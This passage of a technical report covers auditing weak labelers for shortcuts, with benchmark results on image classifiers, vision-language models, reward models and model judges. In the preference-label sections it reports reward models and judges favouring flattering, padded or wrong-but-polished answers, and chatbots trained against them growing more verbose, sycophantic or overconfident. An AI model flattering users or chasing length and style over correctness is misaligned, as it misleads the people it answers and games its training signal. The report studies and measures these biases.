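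Wrong gold labels can make a labeler appear to use the shortcut. If a meadowlark in a forest is wrongly annotated as a waterbird and a labeler correctly calls it a landbird, the test counts this as an error on a waterbird on land, as if the labeler had gone by the background. As with failed edits, wrong gold labels can account for a large share of a good labeler's apparent errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the five most accurate models were tested on a hard image benchmark, and between 42% and 48% of their errors were on images flagged as mislabeled.

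### Whether the benchmarks measure shortcut use

Even with correct labels, a benchmark may not measure what its users think it does. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods and found that benchmarks often disagreed about which methods work. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains a network's last layer on group-balanced data, was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. The methods' scores varied about as much on one benchmark as on the other, so the disagreement was not caused by all the methods scoring near the maximum.

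Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. *ERM failure*: a model with ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is training that minimizes average error.)
2. *Discriminative power*: different training methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks where the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

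To measure that difficulty, they train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. $K$ depends on how often the shortcut and the label coincide, and on how easily the particular model can learn each of them. For example, a model that takes only grayscale images can't use color as a shortcut, however well color predicts the label.

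The table gives their results for ten benchmarks. The two "spread" columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is higher when agreement with other benchmarks drops more steeply as the difference in $K$ grows.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
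| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST (colored digits) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

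Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the three requirements, MNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet only the first two, and the other seven meet all three. Their conclusion about ImageNet-9 applies to its use as a benchmark with groups. It doesn't affect the comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand, which needs no groups.

The Animals vs. Plants result may be the most useful for an audit. The team built Animals vs. Plants as a control, using images from Asia and Europe. A model can't easily tell which continent an image comes from, so it has no practical shortcut. Accuracy still varied enough across groups to meet the first requirement, so an auditor who finds uneven accuracy needs further evidence, such as a test with swapped backgrounds, before blaming a shortcut.

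The validity scores also have weaknesses. The paper gives no numerical cutoffs, and Animals vs. Plants passes the second requirement with a spread only 0.8 points wider than ImageNet-9's, which fails it. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the top score for convergent validity, probably partly because one is a copy of the other with new backgrounds.

Bell and colleagues suggest that anyone choosing a training method find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ and use whatever works best there. In most of their tests, this beat choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but never by more than about two points. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender annotations come from outside observers and could reinforce harmful views of gender.

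### Results for vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can label photographs without training on the dataset. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) gave three such models the definition of a waterbird and asked whether each Waterbirds image contained one. The last column of the table averages the two drops in accuracy when a bird is on the wrong background.

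| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% | 22.6 points |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% | 23.2 points |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 34.2 points |

The background changes Llama's and Qwen's accuracy by almost the same amount, but Llama's worst-group accuracy is much lower (39.0% versus 64.0%). Llama scores lower because it calls too many birds waterbirds, even against land backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy combines this tendency with the effect of the shortcut, so it exaggerates the difference in how much the two models rely on the background. An auditor should therefore report accuracy for all four groups.

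Telling a model to ignore the background doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Roder and Schweighofer gave that instruction to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer model, its average accuracy was 86.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 70.6%, slightly below the 74.9% they got from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

On CelebA, by contrast, the old weakness on blond men has nearly disappeared. Hosseini and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL classified 96.6% of them correctly. It did worst on women without blond hair, at 74.8%, although many of its apparent errors were on people whose hair color is ambiguous.

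Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds too artificial for such models, and their main contribution is a way to find shortcuts in ordinary photographs. For each object, SpurLens works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear near the object, and filters remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly each proposed thing appears.
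3. The model under test answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", for example, on the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.
4. The program picks the thing whose presence makes the largest difference to accuracy.

Llama-3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the five models tested recognized objects more often when the chosen cue was present, by an average of 10.5 to 20.4 points depending on the model. Qwen3.5, the newest, recognized 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without it. The same procedure on photographs that lack the object shows whether a cue makes a model report objects that aren't there. Qwen3.5 did so in 6.8% of COCO photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without it.

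People who checked a sample of the detector's rankings agreed with it about 90% of the time or more. Choosing the largest of many differences is a more serious problem, because it exaggerates that difference. If a model is 90% accurate whatever else is in the picture, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 100 photographs has a standard error of about 4 points, and the largest of 20 independent differences will average about 8 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found them statistically significant, but the differences they report are probably still too large. Measuring the chosen cue again on new photographs would correct this. Photographs without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, for instance if the object is smaller, and only an edited image could rule that out.

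### Applying the method to a weak labeler

A good score on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how a labeler will perform on other images. Even for pictures of birds, it tests only one shortcut, the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* adds a faint watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, much as the dataset UrbanCars combines two. For a model with ordinary training, a misleading watermark had only a weak effect on its own. When the background was also misleading, the watermark lowered the score by about 9 more points, which a test that varied only the background would have missed.

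An auditor therefore needs groups from the pool that the labeler will label. People can record the suspected feature for a sample of images with gold labels, then look for more images from the rare groups until each has a few hundred. If the pool contains too few, the auditor can make more by pasting objects onto different backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer needed only 287 hand-marked images to train a model that separates birds from their backgrounds, and used an existing image generator to fill the holes left in the backgrounds. The test set should also include birds pasted onto new backgrounds of their usual kind, to measure how many errors the pasting itself causes.

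Minority images matter for training as well as testing. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 of them from the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the total, the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. A labeler that relies on the background would mislabel most of these images, and that could harm a student model at least as much as removing them.

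## Testing preference labels and model judges with edited answers

Many weak labels now record which of two answers to a prompt is better, and developers use them to train chatbots. These labels come from a *reward model*, which scores each answer, or from a *model judge*, a language model that reads both answers and picks one. Likely shortcuts include an answer's length, formatting and flattery.

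The editing methods for classification also apply to pairs of answers. An auditor can keep the substance equal and make one answer longer or more flattering, or keep the style equal and put an error in one. Putting the error in the longer or more flattering answer gives a counterexample, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

### Same substance, different style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to add more of the feature. It then rewrote the answer again to take the feature out. The test compares the two rewritten versions, because comparing the first rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the feature with other traces of the rewriting.

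The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which a labeler prefers the version with more of the feature. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of three human raters. Averaged over four reward models, the skew rates were:

| Feature added | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |

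A reward model's skew should be compared with people's preferences, not with 50%. The reward models look neutral on jargon and heavily biased toward structure when 50% is the benchmark, but people disliked jargon and liked structure as much as the models did. Three model judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The human choices on individual pairs are less reliable than these averages. For length, 89 pairs had a clear majority, and the published agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only 14 of them. Raters choosing at random among the longer answer, the shorter one and "tie" would have been unanimous about as often. The overall rate, 30 of 89, is more informative because its 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 44% is well below the reward models' 60.1%.

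### Small errors in attractive answers

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) combined both kinds of edit on about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o's answers until they had a right one and a wrong one, checking them with software tests and known solutions.

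The errors can be very small. In an answer about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When a clause of padding was added to the wrong answer, its score rose to 4.66.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing the three versions of the right answer with the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Hard accuracy* covers the three comparisons where the wrong answer is styled more elaborately, *easy accuracy* covers the three where the right answer is, and *normal accuracy* covers the three where the styles match.

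| Model used to score answers (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 53.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The last column shows how much style affects each model's choices. SOLAR leans toward plainer answers and RM-Mistral-7B strongly toward elaborate ones, yet their average accuracies over all nine comparisons are nearly equal, at 64.8% and 63.5%. Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. Answers matched in style can still differ in length. Among the detailed chat answers, the wrong ones average 406 tokens and the right ones 351.

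*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also reports low hard accuracies, ranging from 45% to 60% for five reward models, with a mean of 52.5%. Several of these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The paper gives RM-Mistral-7B 44.6%, ten points more than in the table. The two papers therefore probably average the results differently, and comparing their scores would be misleading.

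Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used a different kind of error, an answer that reads well but doesn't do what the user asked. Their test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs, 319 of them adversarial. For the largest adversarial subset, they took an instruction, found a similar one in the same dataset, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a better-written answer to the second. They kept mostly pairs that ChatGPT judged wrongly, and checked or corrected each one by hand.

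Two experts agreed on 94% of 80 sampled pairs, compared with 63% and 66% agreement on two earlier preference datasets. GPT-4 got 73% of the adversarial pairs right with a simple prompt and 83% with the best one. Two reward models scored 31% and 38%. These scores are now old. Because ChatGPT helped select the pairs, they also partly depend on how similar the tested model is to the one used for selection, as scores on ANLI do.

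### Judging the same pair before and after an edit

A judge may get an edited pair wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the judge on each pair before and after the edit. Its test set, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and starts from human-labeled pairs. For most biases, a language model adds the feature that the bias favors to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. For others, the answers stay the same but swap positions, or the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer the worse one.

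The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after the edit. The table shows it for two model judges, tested on 4,504 pairs, and two reward models, tested on 3,004.

| Labeler | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
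| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 68.9% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

The two reward models are equally accurate on unedited pairs, but the edits lower one model's accuracy by 1.5 points and the other's by 14.2.

The bias sensitivity rate can overstate bias because it also counts flips caused by unstable judgments. For Skywork-V2, harmful flips only slightly outnumber flips in the other direction, and McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, gives p = 0.056. An auditor should report both counts. Averages over many biases can also hide a serious one. Qwen3-8B, for example, reversed 41% of its correct judgments when the edit changed length.

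Zhou and colleagues discarded rewritten pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the answer people had chosen. This filter removes failed edits, but it also removes valid pairs that Gemini judges wrongly. It kept 291 of the 500 length pairs, the fewest for any bias. If some of the discarded pairs were valid, the benchmark understates length bias.

Another approach is to edit both answers in the same way, which should not change their ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks, to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The reward model that had ranked first among the seven of its type lost first place after 18 of the 28.

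RewardBench contains a shortcut. Every correct mathematics solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case.

### How much length is too much

Length can make an answer better, whereas word overlap never makes a hypothesis follow from a premise. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and mentions stress hormones, and a reader could reasonably prefer it. In the data that trained their reward models, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had structure. A labeler that ignored structure completely would fail to match people's preferences, so a test needs an independent standard for when a labeler favors length or structure too much.

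Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human skew rate as that standard. It works well for length and formatting, where the reader's convenience is a large part of what makes an answer good. It is less convincing for flattery, because people may like being flattered and still be worse off for it. When the team fine-tuned reward models to dislike flattery, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. They call this overcorrection, since the models had favored flattery less than people did to begin with. A developer who wants a chatbot that never flatters might call it progress. (The change is also small enough to be chance.)

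Zeng and colleagues would avoid the problem by using only pairs in which one answer is objectively better. For example, an answer that follows the instruction is better than one that ignores it, however well the second is formatted. But such pairs can't be used to test how a labeler chooses between two acceptable answers, a choice that preference labels often record.

This method can test for flattery when the user is mistaken about a fact. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model switches from scoring the right answer higher to scoring a wrong one higher when the user suggests the wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 35% of the time, and one with 8 billion switched 22% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that agreeing with a user's misconception gets a higher average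 score than correcting it on a significant share of prompts.

The most sensible policy is probably to use human rates for matters of taste and objective errors for everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 200 pairs of answers with the same content, one concise and one padded. The weak labeler prefers the longer answer in 128 pairs, or 64%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 57% to 70%, so the labeler does favor length. To find out whether it favors length too much, the auditor asks three people about each pair and takes the majority:

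| Number of pairs (invented) | People prefer longer | People prefer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler prefers longer | 58 | 70 |
| Labeler prefers shorter | 22 | 50 |

People preferred the longer answer in 80 pairs, or 40%. The excess length bias is the difference between the two rates. Because both come from the same pairs, it depends only on the cells where labeler and people disagree, $b = 70$ and $c = 22$:

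$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{48}{200} = 24 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is 24 ± 8.8 points, or about 15 to 33. If people had preferred the longer answer in 120 pairs, with the same number of disagreements, the excess would have been 4 points, with an interval from about −5 to 13. The labeler's choices are identical in both cases, but only the first case gives good evidence of a harmful bias.

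The miscalibration rate is 92/200, or 46%, in both cases. It doesn't show which way the labeler errs, and noise in the human choices inflates it. The interval treats the 200 pairs as a random sample of the answers that matter and the majority votes as fixed, so it doesn't account for bias in how the raters were chosen.

If the labeler is a model judge, the auditor should also show it each pair in both orders. If the longer answer always came second, a preference for the second position would look like a preference for length. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Falcon-180B, prompted to reason before choosing, made the same choice in both orders only 12% of the time.

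### What models learn from biased preferences

Liu, Miao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such biases spread, because they trained the same two small chatbots with two versions of one labeler, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One version was the original. In the other, they edited the final layer so that scores depended less on features such as length and flattery. They trained the chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers and the reward model scores them. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results.

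| Chatbot | Reward model | Mean words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
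| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Qwen's answers grew by 21% with the original reward model, with almost no gain in quality, and by 4% with the edited one. Claude's own biases could have affected the quality ratings, but not the word counts. The experiment shows that the labeler's bias matters, but without a ceiling model it doesn't show how much the answers would have grown with good labels.

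A bias can also pass from labeler to student through a fixed set of labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers under a written constitution, and a reward model then trained on its choices. The reward model scores answers as a weighted sum of named behaviors, so its preferences are easy to read. It gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy.

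Two other results are suggestive. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different datasets. The models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced chatbots that relied less on style. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved its loss of accuracy on rewritten versions of difficult chat pairs. Answers chosen using this model beat those chosen using an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons judged by a Llama model.

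Repairing a labeler can introduce a new bias. Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had the attractive feature. Its accuracy was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on the edited ones, whereas a model that ignored the feature should score about the same on both. The reward model may have learned to penalize answers with the feature, much as BERT learned to reject passives after training on HANS-like examples. Gemini's filtering may also have left the edited pairs easier.

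Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem in the trained chatbot. They penalized length during reinforcement learning, and answers became shorter as intended. But the chatbot also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the pressure onto another feature, because training leads the chatbot to write answers unlike those in the set. They recommend using a repaired reward model to train at least two chatbots or to pick their best answers, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their answers.

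## Scoring the labeler and the student on the same items

To find out whether a labeler's errors on counterexamples carry over to the student, an auditor has to train a student on the labeler's labels and test both on the same items. There is no established standard for this. The procedure below combines the three models used by Burns and colleagues (labeler, student and ceiling model) with a control from one of their side experiments, and tests all four on counterexamples.

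1. Collect counterexamples to the suspected shortcut, along with ordinary items of similar difficulty. Check the gold labels and keep all these items out of the training data.
2. Run the labeler on them, in exactly the way it will label the pool.
3. Have the labeler label part of the pool, and fine-tune the strong model on the result. This is the *pilot student*.
4. Have people label the same part of the pool, and fine-tune a second copy of the strong model on their gold labels. This is the ceiling model.
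5. Take those gold labels, change as many of them at random as the labeler got wrong, and fine-tune a third copy. This is the *control student*.
6. Run the three strong models on the test items and compare all four models' errors item by item.

The three copies should see the same examples for the same number of passes, so that only the labels differ. Step 4 takes the most work, and it is impossible for tasks that nobody can label reliably. A small pilot may also understate the problem. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited weak labels should learn to imitate its labeler perfectly, so a student trained on the whole pool could copy more of the labeler's errors than the pilot student did.

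The control student separates the effect of the error pattern from that of the error rate. The invented labeler in the first section got 670 of 10,000 items wrong, including 180 of the 200 counterexamples. If 670 errors fall at random, only about 13 land on counterexamples, and the control student trains on correct labels for the other 187 counterexamples. Burns and colleagues made such labels by flipping gold labels at random until the accuracy matched a weak model's. An auditor should probably also match the direction of the errors. If the labeler mostly errs toward "entailment", its student trains on too many "entailment" labels, which alone could make it favor that answer.

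### The copying rate

The *copying rate* is the share of the labeler's errors that the student repeats. Suppose the labeler gets 320 of 400 counterexamples wrong, and the other models score as follows:

| Model (invented results) | Errors on the 320 items the labeler gets wrong | Errors on the 80 it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot student | 200 (62.5%) | 40 (50%) |
| Control student | 48 (15%) | 5 (6%) |
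| Ceiling model | 36 (11%) | 4 (5%) |

The raw copying rate is 200/320, or 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. But the ceiling model gets 36 of the same items wrong without ever having seen a weak label, so some of the student's errors would probably have happened anyway. The excess over the ceiling is

$$\frac{200 - 36}{320} \approx 51 \text{ points}.$$

If the student also makes 30 of the ceiling model's 36 errors, the interval for this difference runs from about 45 to 57 points. The control student's result shows that random errors at the same rate account for about 4 of the 51 points, and the pattern of the errors accounts for the rest.

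The last column matters because the copying rate leaves it out. In this example, the labeler got the 80 remaining counterexamples right, but the student gets half of them wrong. The student has apparently learned the shortcut as a general rule and applies it to items where the labeler did not.

The raw rate is especially misleading in a task with two labels, because there is only one wrong answer, so any error the student makes on an item the labeler got wrong counts as agreement. This also applies to the agreement that Burns and colleagues measured on such items, since they turned all 22 of their language datasets into two-label tasks. With more than two labels, an auditor should count only cases where the student gives the same wrong answer as the labeler. Even then, with three labels, two models that err independently and have no preferred wrong answer will agree on half of their shared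 errors.

Ceiling models can also do very badly. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS counterexamples right. If the ceiling model gets more than half the counterexamples wrong, a copying rate of 62.5% is weak evidence that the student copied anything.

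Counterexamples to one shortcut often share a gold label, as they do in HANS, so a student that merely favors the other label will get them wrong, just like one that learned the shortcut. If the models return a score for each answer, the auditor can correct for this. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested language models on sentence pairs with some of the words removed. They subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then picked the answer with the highest result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. It seemed to keep 22% of its above-chance performance before the correction and 49% after it. In an audit, the averages should come from items with balanced labels, because the same answer may be correct for every counterexample.

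### Variation between training runs

The 5-point interval accounts for chance in the choice of test items, but not for chance in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

| Test items | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
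|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS lexical-overlap counterexamples | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject-object swaps only | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – passives only | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| HANS subsequence counterexamples | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| HANS constituent counterexamples | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Someone who trained BERT only once might have concluded either that it never detects swapped subjects and objects or that it usually does. MNLI scores would not have distinguished the two cases.

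If a student's errors vary as much as BERT's did on lexical overlap, two single runs on identical labels will typically differ by about 17 points (12 × √2). An excess of 51 points would still be convincing, but the 4-point difference between the control student and the ceiling model would be indistinguishable from variation between runs. The auditor can reduce this variation by training several copies of each model and comparing the averages, but would need about a dozen copies of each to narrow the interval for a difference to 10 points either way.

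In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with several models and many diagnostic sets. Over ten runs, BERT's scores differed by up to 4 points on HANS as a whole and up to 10 on a set of questions about numbers, while its MNLI scores barely changed. Choosing checkpoints (saved versions of the model from during training) by their scores on part of HANS instead of on MNLI only reduced the standard deviation on the rest of HANS from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

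Larger models are not always more stable. In the same study, the large version of BERT was less stable on HANS than the base version, relative to its variation on MNLI, while for RoBERTa the large version was more stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of each BERT size on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one.

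More recent studies also find large differences between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points) over five runs on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. None of these three papers used counterexamples to a shortcut, so they are only indirect evidence about how much a large student's copying rate would vary.

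### What it means to pass every item

Sometimes a labeler or student makes no errors at all on a set of counterexamples. If its true failure rate on such items is $p$ and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

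By the *rule of three*, an auditor who finds no failures in 300 items can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The approximation is poor for small samples, but the exact formula still works. With ten items, about as many as Delaunay had for each HANS construction, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The bound applies only to the kind of item tested. A perfect score on 300 subject-object swaps would be no evidence about accuracy on passives. In the 100 BERT runs, accuracy reached 66% on the swaps but never went above 4% on passives.

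The bound also requires independent items, and items from one template are nothing like independent. They share a structure and much of their vocabulary, so a model that gets one right will tend to get the others right too. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy between runs into two parts. If $C_i$ is 1 when the model gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then

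$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

If the items were independent, only the first term would remain. For BERT on HANS, that term corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual standard deviation was 1.51. On MNLI, the two figures were 0.18 and 0.24. The variance on HANS was therefore about 230 times what independent items would give, so the score on its 30,000 items was about as stable as a score on 130 independent ones. When the team plotted the correlations between items, those from the same template formed visible blocks.

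Suppose 300 items come from 15 templates, and a model tends to get either all or none of the items from a template right. A perfect score then amounts to 15 successes, and the model could still fail on up to 18% of templates like these. The 18% figure is optimistic because it treats the templates as a random sample of possible constructions, when in practice someone chose them. Intervals for the copying rate are also too optimistic, and an auditor can get a more realistic one by repeatedly resampling whole templates instead of single items.

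### Wrong gold labels

Errors in the gold labels can be more common among counterexamples than among other items. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels in POPE, which asks vision-language models whether a given object is in a photograph. For questions with the answer "no", one version of POPE picks the missing object at random. Of those answers, 0.3% were wrong and 1.3% were debatable. Another version picks objects that often appear alongside the things in the picture, which produces counterexamples to the shortcut of guessing from context. Of those "no" answers, 2.2% were wrong and 7.3% were debatable. This makes sense because an object that belongs in a scene is more likely to be there without the annotators having noticed it. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong. After the corrections, the model with the best average score fell to tenth place out of 17.

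Known errors can also persist for years. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, a kind of sparrow, as a water bird, probably because of the old naming error in Waterbirds.

Wrong gold labels inflate the raw copying rate. Suppose 20 of the 320 invented errors are mistakes in the gold labels, and all the models gave the right answer. The labeler then has 300 true errors, of which the student repeats 180 (60%) and the ceiling model 16 (5%). Excluding the 20 items lowers the raw rate from 62.5% to 60% and raises the excess from 51 to about 55 points. The distortion is much larger for a good labeler. If it has only 40 apparent errors and 20 of them come from wrong gold labels, a student that makes no true errors will seem to copy half of the 40. The ceiling model will seem to do the same, so the excess is zero, as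 it should be.

The items to recheck first are those that every model seems to get wrong. All 100 BERT models gave the "wrong" answer on the same 526 of 9,815 MNLI items, and McCoy and colleagues thought some of those gold labels were mistaken. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a similar search, in which language models relabeled existing test sets and experts reviewed a sample of the disagreements. The search found a considerable number of label errors in every dataset.

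Other items have no single right answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently got wrong and found some room for interpretation in all of them. Such items are better left out of an audit, because a student whose answer differs from the gold label hasn't necessarily made an error.

### Test items that the models have seen

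A strong student may have been trained on the public items of HANS and ANLI during pretraining, but the evidence so far suggests that this has not happened much. Madaan and colleagues searched their pretraining data for eight-token sequences from five NLI test sets and found almost none from HANS but many from the other four. The overlap didn't raise the scores of the two models they had trained on that data.

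Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the OLMo models' public training data for longer, 13-word sequences. They found the premises of 72% of ANLI's round 1 items and 71% of its round 2 items, compared with 21% for MNLI. This is unsurprising, because ANLI's early rounds use Wikipedia passages. Only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses appeared in the data, which suggests that the models were trained on the passages but not on the test items. The models were also no more robust to removed or shuffled words on items whose premises were in the data. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a significant difference, and these went in both directions.

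Both searches covered only pretraining data and looked for exact matches, so they would miss paraphrases and anything added in later training. Writing new items is safest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and used two language models, neither of which they were testing, to write the hypotheses. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept the 368 pairs for which every label matched the intended answer. An auditor could do the same with text from the pool and keep the new items private. Requiring unanimous labels probably makes a test easier, though, because it removes the items that people find hard.

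### Estimating the number of bad weak labels

The labeler's error rate on counterexamples becomes an estimate of the damage once the auditor knows how common counterexamples are in the pool:

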